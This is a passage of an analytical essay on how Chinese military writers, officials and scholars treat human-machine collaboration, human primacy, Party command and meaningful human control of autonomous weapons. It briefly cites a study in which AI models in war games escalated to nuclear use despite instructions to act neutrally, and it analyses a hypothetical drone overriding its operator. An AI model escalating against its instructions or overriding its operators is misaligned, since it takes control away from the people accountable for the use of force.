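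Military authors today draw on Qian mainly when writing about planning and assessment, and even there his influence has weakened. *综合集成研讨厅的研究现状及AI时代发展机遇*, an article from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, acknowledges that interest in the workshop method has cooled and asks whether it is out of date. It then proposes using AI to revive the method for strategic assessment. Wang and colleagues blame the method's limited use on poor understanding and on the technology of the time.

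Writing on drones shows much less of Qian's influence. Neither Zhao and Lü Cong nor Lü Jinhu and colleagues mention Qian. Lü Jinhu and colleagues report that Chinese designs for teaming crewed aircraft with drones mostly follow an architecture framework from the US Department of Defense. The 2025 review of fusion research cites a speech by Qian, but also "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a 1960 paper by the American J. C. R. Licklider. It is therefore risky to explain 人机协同 as a distinctively Chinese philosophy that began with Qian. Urbanomic's *Between the Human and the Machinic* cautions that treating Qian as an early thinker about today's technologies can detach the ideas from their original setting, a theory of how to manage society and the state as one large system.

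There was also an early alternative to "people in the lead". In 1995, *人机一体化系统科学与技术*, by Chen Ying and Lu Yongxiang, proposed systems centred on people in which people and machines would perceive, decide and work together on an equal footing. This is a reasonable description of two partners with different skills, but it doesn't establish who has the final say when they disagree, which is necessary in a strike.

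### From the machine's proposal to the commander's order

The usual Chinese name for sharing decisions in this way is collaborative decision-making (人机协同决策). *浅议军事指挥决策智能化融入*, by Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Jian, describes a process in which software first combines data from many sensors into a picture of the battlefield. The software then generates several plans and picks out the better ones, and a simulation tests them before anyone acts. Zhou and colleagues call AI the battlefield's "all-source analyst". The commander can accept one of the plans, change it or reject them all.

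Zhao and Lü Cong want a control system to take over once the commander of a drone formation has chosen. The system should recognise what the commander intends, turn it into instructions that the drones can follow, and send each instruction to the right drone. If threats change during the mission, it should plan again. This would leave the commander free for "high-level decisions and the confirmation of key events".

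The translation of intent into instructions deserves more attention than Zhao and Lü Cong give it. If the commander orders the formation to hold the column at the bridge, somebody must decide whether the order permits destroying the bridge. A human subordinate might ask, but software may choose a target without asking. The commander would then have approved the plan without seeing the choice that matters most to the people crossing the bridge. She can catch the mistake only if the system shows her the instructions as well as the plan.

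*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* sorts these arrangements by who leads. It recommends that people lead when a problem is open-ended and uncertain, that machines lead when it is more predictable, and that the two cooperate as equals when their strengths complement each other. The review also has its own loop terms, and in its version of "human on the loop" (人在环上), person and machine have "equal decision-making power", as with exoskeletons and artificial limbs. This differs from Zhu and Long's supervisor, who watches and can step in. A person with only a veto does not have equal power over a weapon, because the weapon acts unless she objects.

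All eight of the review's military examples, including Aegis, are American systems. The label "fusion system" indicates that Aegis's crew and computers both contribute to a decision, but it does not indicate that in some settings Aegis can fire without waiting for the crew.

Civilian researchers are more open about what remains unsolved. In *迈向人机共生时代* (2025), Zhu Ao, Liu Huashuo and colleagues list the allocation of decision power among the main problems of 人机协同决策, since a machine may get too much or too little. *以人为中心的人智协同决策* (2025) adds that people find it hard to understand the machine's reasoning and to control its decisions. Because these problems remain open, the word 协同 does not by itself mean that a person is in charge.

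### What changes as time runs short

Iida's study remains a good guide to how PLA authors discussed this between 2017 and early 2020. The most specific proposal it covers comes from an April 2019 *PLA Daily* article by Yuan Yi and two colleagues, who divided command into three levels. At the strategic level, they argued, people should keep control of decisions about senior appointments, when to begin and end a war, and weapons of mass destruction, however good AI becomes. At the campaign level, which covers planning, assigning tasks and distributing resources, people should hand some authority to machines.

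At the tactical level, Yuan and colleagues saw authority already moving to AI at a growing pace, including the authority to choose targets and permit fire. They wanted intelligent systems to have command in air, missile and network defence, where a slow human response could mean failure. But they wanted people to directly command tactical operations that are politically sensitive, have a special purpose or take place in complex surroundings.

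Roff and Moyes wanted human judgement about each attack. Yuan and colleagues' approach is almost the reverse, because it could let a machine choose every target while people made every decision about the war as a whole.

Their exceptions might narrow the gap, since a town full of civilians is complex. However, somebody has to recognise that an operation is exceptional before the machine starts making decisions. If the battle moves from open country into the town at night, the commander may not have time to take back authority. Their case is also weaker at the campaign level. They expect AI to save labour and time there, but a headquarters is seldom as rushed as a missile-defence crew.

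Other writers in Iida's study disagreed about where the process would end. Dong Jianmin argued that commanders deciding alone would decide too late, and wanted software that prompts them to decide. Li Minghai expected more advanced neural networks to eventually make decisions, including strategic ones, without human participation. Wang Ronghui of the PLA's academy for armoured forces held that people would remain at the centre of the decision cycle because machines could not surpass human creativity and adaptability.

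Iida found that most authors expected people and AI to complement each other, and many insisted on human authority over high-level decisions, but they had not agreed on how to divide roles between the two. Some wrote of "joint" decision-making and others of "mixed" decision-making, which Iida took as a sign that the debate was still open. He also saw no sign that the PLA was organising or equipping units for intelligentized warfare. In a footnote, Iida cites another Japanese scholar, Asano Ryo, who saw a divide between enthusiastic theorists and more reluctant practitioners. Theorists probably write more of the essays, so the essays may underrepresent practitioners' reluctance.

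### What Zhao and Lü Cong ask of a drone

Zhao Xiangang, who also appears in Iida's study, wrote with You Bitao in July 2019 that the relation between people and machines would change from master and servant to partners, and that uncrewed forces would sometimes carry out missions independently. The April 2023 essay by Zhao and Lü Cong still calls the drone a "partner", but also an extended "arm" of the crewed platform, which keeps command of the formation. "Partner" can therefore describe a drone that takes orders. The change from 2019 may not mean that Zhao had become more cautious, because the two pieces have different co-authors.

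Zhao and Lü Cong want a drone that can hold its place in the formation and avoid threats by itself while carrying out the crewed platform's orders. Their main reason is the crew's workload, since the people commanding the formation must operate their own aircraft or vehicle while revising the plan, assigning tasks and correcting whatever goes wrong. Zhao and Lü Cong fear that the strain of doing all this by hand may break up the formation's coordination and make the mission fail. They add that a crew controlling every movement could not keep up with a fast, uncertain fight.

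Zhao and Lü Cong write that a drone should have the amount of autonomy that suits its formation and the closeness of the teaming, rather than as much as possible. They divide the closeness of teaming into three levels. At the first, a crewed unit only receives data from the drone's sensors. At the second, it also controls the payload, meaning whatever the drone carries. At the third, it controls the drone's movements as well. They warn that closer teaming is not always better. For example, an artillery unit using a distant reconnaissance drone needs the pictures, but having to fly the drone would only distract it, and a control station in the rear can do that instead.

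These levels measure how much of the drone a unit operates, not how freely the drone can attack. The artillery unit at the lowest level still decides when its own guns fire, while a fighter crew at the highest level might control the drones' flight and weapons through software that chooses the targets. The requirement that a commander confirm key events comes closest to a rule about authority. Zhao and Lü Cong illustrate it with a foreign system that lets one air mission commander manage several drones and alerts that commander when the mission reaches an important decision, but they never list the key events. Firing a missile seems an obvious one, but an officer could read the phrase as covering only the order to begin the search.

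### Collaboration does not settle control

Human-machine collaboration divides work between people and machines to make them more effective. Human control over weapons concerns who may authorise force and who may stop it, so collaboration can improve while control gets worse, or the reverse.

The officer in the earlier example has four drones hunting for launchers. Each finds a possible launcher within the same minute. She needs twenty seconds to judge each picture, so she can judge only three in that minute. A designer who wants the best result from the formation will let software handle the fourth picture, since that drone would otherwise be idle and the launcher might drive away. If only she could authorise an attack, the fourth drone would have to circle until she was ready. Using the software improves the collaboration, but if the software is also permitted to fire, she loses control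 over one attack in four.

Chinese designs do allow this kind of shift. Zhao and Lü Cong want their system to redistribute the "weight" of tasks between crewed and uncrewed platforms as the situation changes. Lü Jinhu and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the software's autonomy rises or falls with the workload of the pilot and the mission commander. In the other, which has a human on the loop, a software layer adjusts how much authority the people and the drones each have. Neither text says that such a system should be able to give itself permission to fire. But unless the designers keep that permission separate from the other tasks, the officer is most likely to lose control over it when the fighting is heaviest.

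Lü Jinhu and colleagues also classify formations by the drones' autonomy, and the officer's order to search the square could fit any of their types. In a fully centralised formation, the drones support her aircraft, so they might send her pictures and wait. In a partly distributed one, her aircraft helps the drones decide, so they might select the launchers themselves and refer only doubtful cases to her. In a formation with no centre, her aircraft complements the drones as an equal and they can decide by themselves, so once she had assigned the area, they could share out the targets without her. All of these are manned-unmanned teaming, yet her power to authorise a strike ranges from complete to none. She can stop a strike only if the designers gave her an abort command.

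The two aims also differ when the radio link fails. Lü Jinhu and colleagues list, among the challenges of safety and reliability, ensuring that the formation completes its task if communications break down. An engineer concerned with human control might instead want to ensure that the drones stop. Much of what Lü and colleagues say about safety concerns the crewed aircraft, which drones protect by taking on dangerous work. That is a good reason for collaboration, but it does not protect people who might be attacked by mistake, such as the driver of a lorry that looks like a launcher.

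Tight control can also make collaboration worse. If the officer insisted on steering every drone and approving every turn, she could have no attention left for deciding whether the target is lawful. A better division of labour would support her control by letting the drones fly and search while software discards the obvious mistakes, leaving her time to judge each remaining target and the power to refuse it. Chinese authors could describe this arrangement as 人机协同, but they could use the same term for drones that fire without her approval, so the term alone is no evidence that a person approves each strike.

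### "Many shades of grey"

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) offer the most ambitious English-language explanation of this variety in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. They use "interaction" to mean the whole relation between human control and machine autonomy, and find that China's understanding of it contains "many shades of grey". They note that China has repeatedly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defines those weapons narrowly.

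Their method combines research on norms, the shared standards of proper behaviour, with practice theory, which studies international politics through what people routinely do. They examine Chinese actors in four areas: the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. They argue that practices in these areas compete, and that each produces its own sense of how much human control is appropriate, which pulls China's position on autonomous weapons in different directions. Under this approach, an engineer's habit of treating drones as equal partners can shape ideas of acceptable control even if the engineer never writes about ethics.

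The Chinese texts on collaboration support the finding that views vary. Lü Jinhu and colleagues allow for a formation with no centre, while Zhao and Lü Cong keep the crewed platform in command. It is harder to show that these views compete, because an engineer listing possible designs and an officer recommending one may be answering different questions. Defence is also the hardest of the four areas for outsiders to study through practice, because the PLA publishes essays about drones far more readily than the orders its crews follow.

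*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) offers a rival explanation. Drawing on official, military and academic sources, it identifies strategic ambiguity as one of the defining principles of Chinese debate on the subject, because ambiguity lets China balance international cooperation against national security. On this account the vagueness is deliberate, whereas Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute it to the practices of different groups. Both could be right if competing practices produced the different formulas and officials then found it useful not to choose among them.

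Comparing drafts could help show whether the vagueness is deliberate or comes mainly from competing practices. If it is deliberate, the same passages should stay vague each time officials revise a text. If it comes mainly from competing practices, the wording should vary more with the ministry or institute that wrote it, and become more uniform once those bodies have to agree on a single rule. Vagueness alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Nor is it evidence that China is unusual, since the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also deliberately flexible.

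## Human primacy and the Party's command of the army

Human primacy is the principle that people lead and machines assist. It gives people the final say, which the term 人机协同 (human-machine collaboration) leaves open. Chinese authors and officials express the principle as 以人为主 ("people in the lead", the phrase associated with Qian Xuesen), 人类主导 ("human leadership") or 由人主导 ("led by people"). A similar phrase, 以人为本, differs from 以人为主 by one character but concerns whose interests a policy should serve. Officials translate it as "people-centred". A government could claim to be people-centred while letting machines do all the fighting, on the ground that this spares its soldiers.

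Statements of human primacy can be predictions, such as "People will always command armies", or rules, such as "Only people may order an attack". Better software could prove the prediction wrong, but the rule would still apply if machines became better at choosing targets. Chinese authors often shift from one to the other, and the common sentence "AI cannot replace commanders" can mean either.

### The decisive factor

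The doctrine behind human primacy dates back at least to 1938, when Mao Zedong argued in his lectures *On Protracted War* that weapons are important in war but people are decisive. Mao was explaining how a poorly armed country could outlast Japan by mobilising its population. In a CNA study, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) connect this Marxist and Maoist idea with what PLA authors now write about AI.

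Mao's claim is about what wins wars, so it has little bearing on whether a machine may choose a target. A country could win through the courage of its people and still use weapons that nobody supervises.

Some Chinese scholars are impatient with the doctrine that people are the decisive factor and ultimately determine equipment. In *现代化战争中的人和装备* ("People and equipment in modernised war"), Jia Yushu (2020), of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, allows that the doctrine may be sound as abstract philosophy, but considers it laughable as an answer to practical questions because both people and equipment vary so much. Jia complains that most people treat it as sacred dogma, and wants anyone who uses it to specify which people they mean.

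When an autonomous weapon is used, the decisive people could be the crew that fires it, the general who plans the operation, the engineers who write the software or the Party leaders who start the war. If the engineers are the decisive people, human primacy is compatible with a weapon that nobody can stop after launch.

### What *PLA Daily* published in 2023

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, made the most systematic check of how recent PLA writing treats the doctrine. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. Takagi counts 40 articles on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing what people think and feel, and 10 on understanding the battlefield.

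Takagi found that Chinese theorists discuss AI's weaknesses at length, though some American experts believe they overlook them. The theorists warn that unmanned weapons may act against their operators' intentions, that biased data may cause malfunctions, and that fast machines may start or escalate a war before political leaders can react. Some add that AI has no morality or empathy and does not understand the laws of war, and they want a human-in-the-loop approach to regulate it. Others predict that people will dominate the battlefield for the foreseeable future, but only until the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

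Other writers in the sample look forward to that date and describe AI entering command in three phases. At first it improves human decisions, for instance by answering a commander's questions about similar past wars. Then it drafts entire operational plans from the commander's guidance, and finally it dominates decisions on the battlefield. These writers think AI may well surpass most commanders, and that eventually only another AI will be able to defeat it. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers and is betting on AI anyway, because its theorists think first-class armies design new forms of war and second-class armies respond to them.

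Takagi counts the articles by topic but not by position, so the study doesn't show how many authors expect people to stay in charge. The subject also appears outside *PLA Daily*. The navy's newspaper published an article for sailors by Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, in a series on intelligent warfare.

### Machines need people, war is between people, command is an art

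Pollpeter and Kerrigan find these three arguments in Chinese military writing for a lasting human role. One is that machines need people, because people design every intelligent weapon, decide when to go to war and command the forces that fight it. Under this argument, a weapon has only the purposes people give it, so people remain in charge even if none are on the battlefield.

In March 2021, *PLA Daily* published a debate about whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. A writer named Hong argued that more intelligent weapons need more high-level commanders, and that although the confrontation may be unmanned, "combat control must be manned". Liang, on the other side, expected unmanned systems to conduct nearly all combat eventually, with very few human casualties. Metcalf (2022) translates parts of the exchange in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, a review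 in *Frontiers in Big Data*.

Hong's premises are true, but they are also true of a landmine, which people design, lay and use for their own purposes. They do not show that anyone controls a particular explosion. By writing "must", Hong turns a description into a rule that the premises do not support. The premise that machines work only with what people give them may also stop being true, since writers in Takagi's sample expect AI to upgrade itself and to devise tactics without studying human warfare.

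The argument that war is between people treats it as a contest of wills. War is violence that some people use to make others give in, and only people have a will to impose or to lose, so a machine can be an instrument of war but never a party to it. *PLA Daily*'s editors expressed the first premise in January 2025, when they introduced an essay by Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Technology keeps changing the face of war, they wrote, but has not changed its violent nature or its coercive purpose. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental work.)

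This argument identifies whose war it is but not who may choose the targets, since one government can coerce another with drones that select every target themselves. The argument is stronger for decisions that depend on working out what an opponent is thinking. According to another *PLA Daily* article, summarised in *PLA Watch #1* (Morris and Gao, 2025), deterrence relies on human judgement, which AGI lacks, and AGI's speed and rigidity would leave less room for bargaining. The article cites a Cornell University study in which AI models in war games escalated to nuclear use even when instructed to act neutrally. But Morris and Gao also found PLA-affiliated researchers who expect AI to make deterrence more stable by improving perception and signalling. Both camps base their case on predictions about what will work, so if the optimists are right, the same reasoning would favour a larger role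 for machines.

The argument that command is an art rests on the uncertainty of war. Enemies hide and deceive, so a commander needs imagination and intuition, whereas a machine calculates from data about the past. The writers Takagi cites add that intercepted messages and reconnaissance pictures lack the labels that machine learning often needs, and that many are incomplete or planted by the enemy.

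This is a prediction too, and a program that regularly beat good commanders in realistic conditions would refute it. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so the prediction is less secure than it was then. It also applies only to the parts of war that take artistry, such as misleading an enemy division about where an attack will come. Deciding whether a fast radar track is a missile takes very little. The argument alone therefore doesn't rule out leaving the plan to the general and letting a machine decide when to fire, much as Yuan Yi and colleagues proposed in 2019.

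Hong gave another reason, which does not depend on how well machines perform. Fighting from a distance, Hong argued, makes it easier to choose war and weakens moral restraint, so people must keep the "right to fire" of intelligent weapons. This rule governs the most important step. Hong cited the many civilians killed by American drones in "Southwest Asia", but people held the right to fire those drones' missiles, so the deaths support Hong's worry about distance much better than they support the remedy.

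### "Humans plan and AI executes"

On 31 December 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article arguing that AI cannot replace human decision-making on the battlefield. The South China Morning Post covered it in January 2025, and The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, carried the story under the headline *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. The headline overstates the article's authority by attributing its view to "China's military".

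The article mixes predictions about AI with rules for its use. It says AI lacks self-awareness, operates within the limits of its algorithms and often produces unoriginal responses. These limitations could change. It also says AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment" because it cannot take responsibility for its decisions. That reason would still apply if the technology improved greatly, because a court could not try even a machine that chose targets perfectly.

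The recommendations are harder to apply than the headline suggests. The article favours a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", with some human oversight. It also says machines should analyse data and suggest actions while "final decisions rest with human commanders", which requires people to act last rather than early. An officer who draws a search area and lets her drones fire satisfies the first recommendation, because she planned and AI executed. She made the final decision only if that means the order to search rather than the order to shoot.

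According to the article, human operators typically make the final decisions even in autonomous missile defence, to ensure accountability. Aegis is a counterexample in some of its settings. Yuan and colleagues had argued for the opposite arrangement in the same newspaper.

### The defence ministry's statement of March 2026

Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of National Defence, gave an official version of human primacy on 11 March 2026. A reporter had asked him about reports that the Pentagon wanted American technology companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that giving AI too much influence over war decisions, or giving algorithms power over life and death, erodes ethical restraint and accountability and risks a loss of control. He added that the disaster in the film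 *The Terminator* could become real.

Jiang's answer differs between the Chinese and English versions of the ministry's text. In Chinese, he said that military applications of AI should be 由人主导, "led by people". The English version has "human primacy must be upheld" and adds a requirement, absent from the Chinese, that all relevant weapon systems be under human control. Xinhua, the state news agency, put this requirement in the opening sentence of its English report, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Foreign readers therefore received a more definite commitment than Chinese readers did.

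Beijing makes this promise in Chinese as well as in English. Wu Qian, then the ministry's spokesperson, made it in Chinese in November 2023, and China repeated it in Chinese in its 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI.

| Speaker and date | Wording | Literal sense |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Qian, November 2023 | 有关武器系统永远处于人类控制之下 | The weapon systems concerned are always under human control |
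| China's UN submission, 2025 | 由人控制相关武器系统 | People control the weapon systems concerned |
| Jiang Bin, March 2026, in Chinese | 由人主导 | Led by people |
| Jiang Bin, March 2026, in English | "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control" | (Not in the Chinese) |

Leading is looser than controlling, since a general leads an army without controlling each shot, so 由人主导 could describe an army whose machines choose most of their own targets. "Relevant" is also vague, because none of these passages specifies which weapons it covers. Jiang's objection to AI influencing war decisions "excessively" implies that some influence is acceptable. The phrase about algorithms holding power over life and death comes closest to a rule about firing, but Jiang used it to criticise the United States and did not describe what a Chinese crew may do.

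*Silver Tongued* (Ellis, 2026), a master's thesis from Taiwan's National Chengchi University, compares 15 Chinese texts for international audiences with 16 for domestic ones and argues that China deliberately tailors what it says about autonomous weapons to its audience. Ellis would probably see the difference between the two versions as part of this pattern. The need for human control is a theme in both groups of texts, however, so it is not only a message for foreign audiences. The extra clause in March 2026 could also have come from a translator adding a familiar phrase.

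The clearest rule from China's leadership covers only the use of nuclear weapons. When Xi Jinping met US President Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that human beings, not AI, should decide on their use. This rule leaves much less room for interpretation than "led by people", but it does not apply to conventionally armed drones.

### Controllable (可控)

In its 2025 submission, China calls for AI to be 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable). 可控 combines 可 ("can be") with 控 ("control"), and its usual opposite is 失控 ("out of control"). The ministry used 失控 in the title of Jiang's statement, where the English version has "technological runaway".

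可控 ("controllable") means that someone could control a system, whether or not anyone is doing so. A drone with an abort command is 可控 in this sense even if nobody is watching the screen. The word also doesn't specify who holds the control, so an engineer, an officer and a Party official could each call a weapon controllable and have a different person in mind.

A similar expression, 自主可控, is common in Chinese technology policy. It usually means that China makes a technology itself and does not depend on foreign suppliers. A reader might think it refers to machines that are autonomous yet controllable, because 自主 is also the word for "autonomous" in 自主武器 (autonomous weapon).

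A September 2024 article in China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, says that to make AI-guided weapons controllable, designers should build them for human-machine collaboration with people controlling the process, and give operators regular updates so that they can intervene in time. This goes further than just calling for "controllable" weapons, because it requires somebody who is informed and able to act. The article argues for control, among other reasons, because weapons out of control could seriously threaten their own side or fall into the hands of terrorists. An army could want controllable weapons for these reasons alone, even if it had no concern for the enemy's civilians.

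### The Party and the gun

In 1938 Mao also said that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. This principle is now called the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces (党对军队绝对领导). Party committees operate throughout the PLA, and political officers share authority with military commanders. For a Chinese officer, then, "control" can mean the Party's control of the army as well as a person's control of a machine.

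The Party maintains this control mainly by managing people. Soldiers swear to obey its leadership, attend political classes, and depend on it for promotion. Morris and Gao describe January 2025 guidelines that specify which failures of political discipline and military preparedness deserve punishment. These methods don't work on drones, which can't be promoted or punished.

Metcalf argues from this difference that autonomy is an ethical problem for the PLA above all because it takes a weapon out of the Party's control. The PLA treats military ethics as a political matter under the Party's guidance, in which good conduct follows from obeying the Party. Its ethics training teaches that the Party's control is beyond dispute. But the operator of a lethal autonomous weapon must at some point "relinquish" control to its software, which Metcalf considers unacceptable under current PLA doctrine.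 He calls the PLA's task "squaring the circle", since it wants the benefits of autonomous weapons while the Party demands absolute control. He expects the PLA to field such weapons once it has solved this problem.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Metcalf quotes a political officer who describes military ethics as a model of "socialist core values", along with a 2017 slogan that begins "Follow the Party!" The step from military ethics in general to the ethics of AI is harder to support because, as Metcalf acknowledges, none of the sources on AI ethics mentions the Party. Hong appealed to the law of war. In a 2020 *PLA Daily* article, Wu and Qiao worried that designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors would all share the blame for a smart weapon's mistake, making it hard to hold anyone responsible. Two researchers at the National University of Defense Technology preferred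 weapons that combine people and machines because they considered human judgement safe and stable, and they cited only foreign sources.

Metcalf suggests that these authors may take the Party's role for granted, and that PLA researchers often express a concern by summarising Western scholars, since recommending policy is the Party's prerogative. Both suggestions are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test, because Metcalf could count an article that mentioned the Party as evidence and explain away one that did not. It is fairer to conclude that PLA authors have published the same worries about AI as Western authors, and that the political motive is an inference from how the PLA treats ethics elsewhere.

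The claim about doctrine also looks too broad. If the ASN-301 works like the Harpy, China already has a weapon whose software chooses the target, so the Party does not reject weapons for that reason alone.

Some machines may be easier for the Party to control than officers. A drone does not take bribes, defect or join a coup, and headquarters can change the software in a thousand drones at once. Morris and Gao see signs that Beijing is worried the PLA is not heeding Xi's warnings about corruption. Leaders with that worry might welcome weapons that reduce the number of people they have to trust. But they would have more reason to fear software that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can take over.

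### Two orders to destroy a bridge

An attack can be unlawful even when human control works. Suppose an officer orders a drone to destroy a bridge while she can see families fleeing across it on her screen, and the drone hits it at exactly the time she set. The attack is unlawful because the harm to civilians is excessive compared with the bridge's small military value. But the officer chose the target, understood the weapon and could have stopped it, and investigators will know whom to charge.

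An ethics of following the Party condemns her only if she acted against what the Party wanted. If the Central Military Commission had told its forces to obey the law of war, she broke discipline and it can punish her. If the Commission had approved the strike, the law still provides grounds for objecting, but that ethics does not. Hong's rule about the right to fire does not help the families either, because a person had that right and used it.

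If the drone's software recognises the people on the bridge as civilians and breaks off the attack, even though the officer repeats her order, the families survive. But by Hong's standard the weapon has failed, because unmanned weapons are supposed to "operate according to human assumptions". A humanitarian lawyer may be glad of the result and still distrust the drone, since a weapon that overrides its operator could later misidentify civilians as soldiers and keep attacking after she orders it to stop.

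But the Party may still have been in control when the drone refused the officer's order. If engineers wrote the law of war into its software, as Xiao Xingfu proposed, and did so on the Commission's instructions, then a standing order from the top overrode the officer's local one. That would strengthen the Party's absolute leadership, which is partly meant to restrain officers. The same kind of software could also block an officer's attack for purely political reasons, for instance because the target lies across a border that Beijing does not want to violate.

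Every army wants obedient weapons, and an American general would probably also ground a drone that disobeyed orders. Armies also need obedience to carry out humanitarian law, because a commander who is responsible for preventing crimes needs people and weapons that follow her orders. A wish for control can therefore be both political and humanitarian.

The two motives often justify the same features, such as a dependable abort command and a record of who ordered what. If jamming cuts the radio link, a Party official who fears unauthorised attacks and a lawyer who fears unsupervised ones would both want the drone to break off its attack. The pressure to let it continue comes from wanting to win the battle. Wu and Qiao's worry about scattered responsibility is also relevant to both motives, since a Party disciplinary body and a war crimes court each need to know who made the decision.

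Human primacy and Party command require different things when an order is unlawful. If the Party wants only obedience, a record that its own officials can read is enough, but people harmed by the attack need someone outside the chain of command who can establish that the order was wrong. China's 2025 submission calls people the 最终责任主体, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates as the "final subject of responsibility". This rules out blaming a drone but doesn't specify who may hold an officer or her superiors to account.

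## Meaningful human control (有意义的人类控制) in Chinese scholarship

An officer who approves a target without understanding it, or without time to refuse, is the "final subject of responsibility" only in a formal sense. The main term Chinese scholars use to discuss what more the officer would need is 有意义的人类控制, a word-for-word translation of the English "meaningful human control". 有意义的 means "having meaning", 人类 means "human" and 控制 means "control".

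### How the phrase reached Chinese readers

In March 2014 the ICRC invited officials from 21 countries and 13 independent experts to Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The experts included Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who campaign for limits on such weapons. Niu Yifeng of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology attended with officials from China's foreign and defence ministries and spoke in the session on military uses. According to the ICRC's summary, participants in that session saw the importance of keeping human control over targeting but were not clear what "meaningful human control" was, so the Chinese participants encountered both the phrase and the dispute about it.

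The ICRC published its Chinese version of the proceedings, *自主武器系统* (2017), three and a half years later. Its translators used 有意义的人类控制 throughout, but they paraphrased the loop terms. For in, on and out of the loop, they wrote that a weapon "needs human intervention" (需要人类干预), "allows human intervention" (可进行人类干预) or "needs no human intervention" (无需人类干预). These paraphrases explain what the person can do, whereas 有意义的 only reproduces the English adjective "meaningful", whose meaning was disputed.

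Translating "meaningful" as 有意义 also loses part of its meaning. In everyday Chinese, 有意义 usually describes something worthwhile, such as a day spent volunteering. The English word can mean that too, but in politics it often means "more than token", as in "meaningful consultation". A Chinese reader new to the debate is less likely to understand 有意义 in this second sense.

Chinese texts also use several other renderings of "meaningful human control". In the Chinese text of its 2016 statement to the CCW, *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* ("Views of the ICRC on autonomous weapon systems"), the ICRC wrote that it was unclear what would make human control 有意义 (meaningful), 适当 (appropriate) or 有效 (effective). Elsewhere it used 有效控制 ("effective control") for the way armies restrict existing missile defences to one task, a few types of target, and a limited area and time, with a person who can switch the weapon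 off. The term implies that the control must work, but not that this person must know much about what the weapon is shooting at. Lawyers may also misread the term, because they use it for a test of when a government is responsible for the acts of an armed group.

In the Chinese text of the UN Secretary-General's report *致命自主武器系统* (2024), UN translators used 人实际控制, "actual control by people", where English-speaking diplomats say "meaningful human control". 实际 also appears in 实际控制线, the Line of Actual Control between China and India, and suggests control in fact rather than on paper, which preserves the sense of "more than token". According to the same report, several governments consider human input insufficient if it is nominal (名义), meaning that it makes no real difference to how the weapon selects or engages targets.

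In Taiwan, Lin (2024) uses the term 有意義之人為控制 in *AI自主性武器系統之國際規範秩序*. It keeps "meaningful" but replaces 人類 (human) with 人為 (done by people), which puts slightly more emphasis on human action. This Taiwanese example is not evidence of mainland usage.

| Chinese wording | Literal sense | What it keeps of "meaningful" | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 有意义的人类控制 | Human control that has meaning | The word, and its openness | Much of the sense of "more than token" |
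| 适当的人类控制 | Appropriate human control | The idea that quality matters | Any fixed minimum |
| 有效控制 | Effective control | The demand that control works | The person's understanding |
| 人实际控制 | Actual control by people | The contrast with nominal control | Understanding, and time to think |
| 人类控制 | Human control | Nothing | Any standard of quality |

### A case for the concept from the Central Party School

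Wang Zhitao works at the Central Party School, which trains senior Communist Party officials. In *论自主武器的人道主义规制* (2024) ("On the humanitarian regulation of autonomous weapons"), an article for a human rights law journal, Wang defends meaningful human control and treats it as the test case for regulating these weapons. Wang argues that human oversight keeps the use of a weapon within the basic limits of humanitarian law, makes it clearer whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong, and is consistent with Immanuel Kant's philosophy of moral responsibility and human dignity.

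Kant held that people are ends in themselves, that nobody may treat them merely as means, and that only a being that can act on moral reasons can be morally responsible. A machine cannot act on moral reasons. Wang's third ground is therefore close to Christof Heyns's argument from dignity, and Wang does not look for a specifically Chinese basis for it.

Wang then finds that the concept's basic elements and its application in law are unclear, which weakens its effect on actual weapons. Masoud Zamani, a law lecturer in Canada, makes the same criticism in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). Zamani traces the problem to Article 36's original paper, in which the group used the phrase both for something a government should ensure in each attack and for a threshold for deciding which weapons to ban.

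Wang criticizes scholars for treating the elements of control in isolation (孤立化). The UN report may be an example. It lists sufficient information, room for judgement, limits on targets, limits on time and area, the ability to change the mission and the ability to stop the weapon as separate items, but these depend on one another. An abort button is of little use to an operator who doesn't know what the weapon is about to hit, and even the best information doesn't help her if it arrives two seconds before impact.

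Wang also thinks regulators concentrate too much on the weapon's operation. A rule about the moment of firing cannot fix a badly tested sensor, so there is a good case for looking at design and review as well. But governments could use control at these earlier stages to excuse a lack of human control when the weapon operates. Wang's criticism leaves open a question from the ICRC's 2016 statement, which accepted that people can exercise control during development and deployment but asked whether that is enough to make up for having little or none while the weapon selects and attacks its targets.

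Wang explores "graded and categorised" regulation (分级分类监管) as a remedy. 分级 means sorting by level and 分类 means sorting by kind, and Chinese regulators already use the paired terms for data and generative AI. Wang wants the parties to the CCW to settle the legal status of meaningful human control and adopt an additional protocol that makes it a binding principle. Governments would then build graded rules on that principle, with international and national weapons reviews and several forms of accountability.

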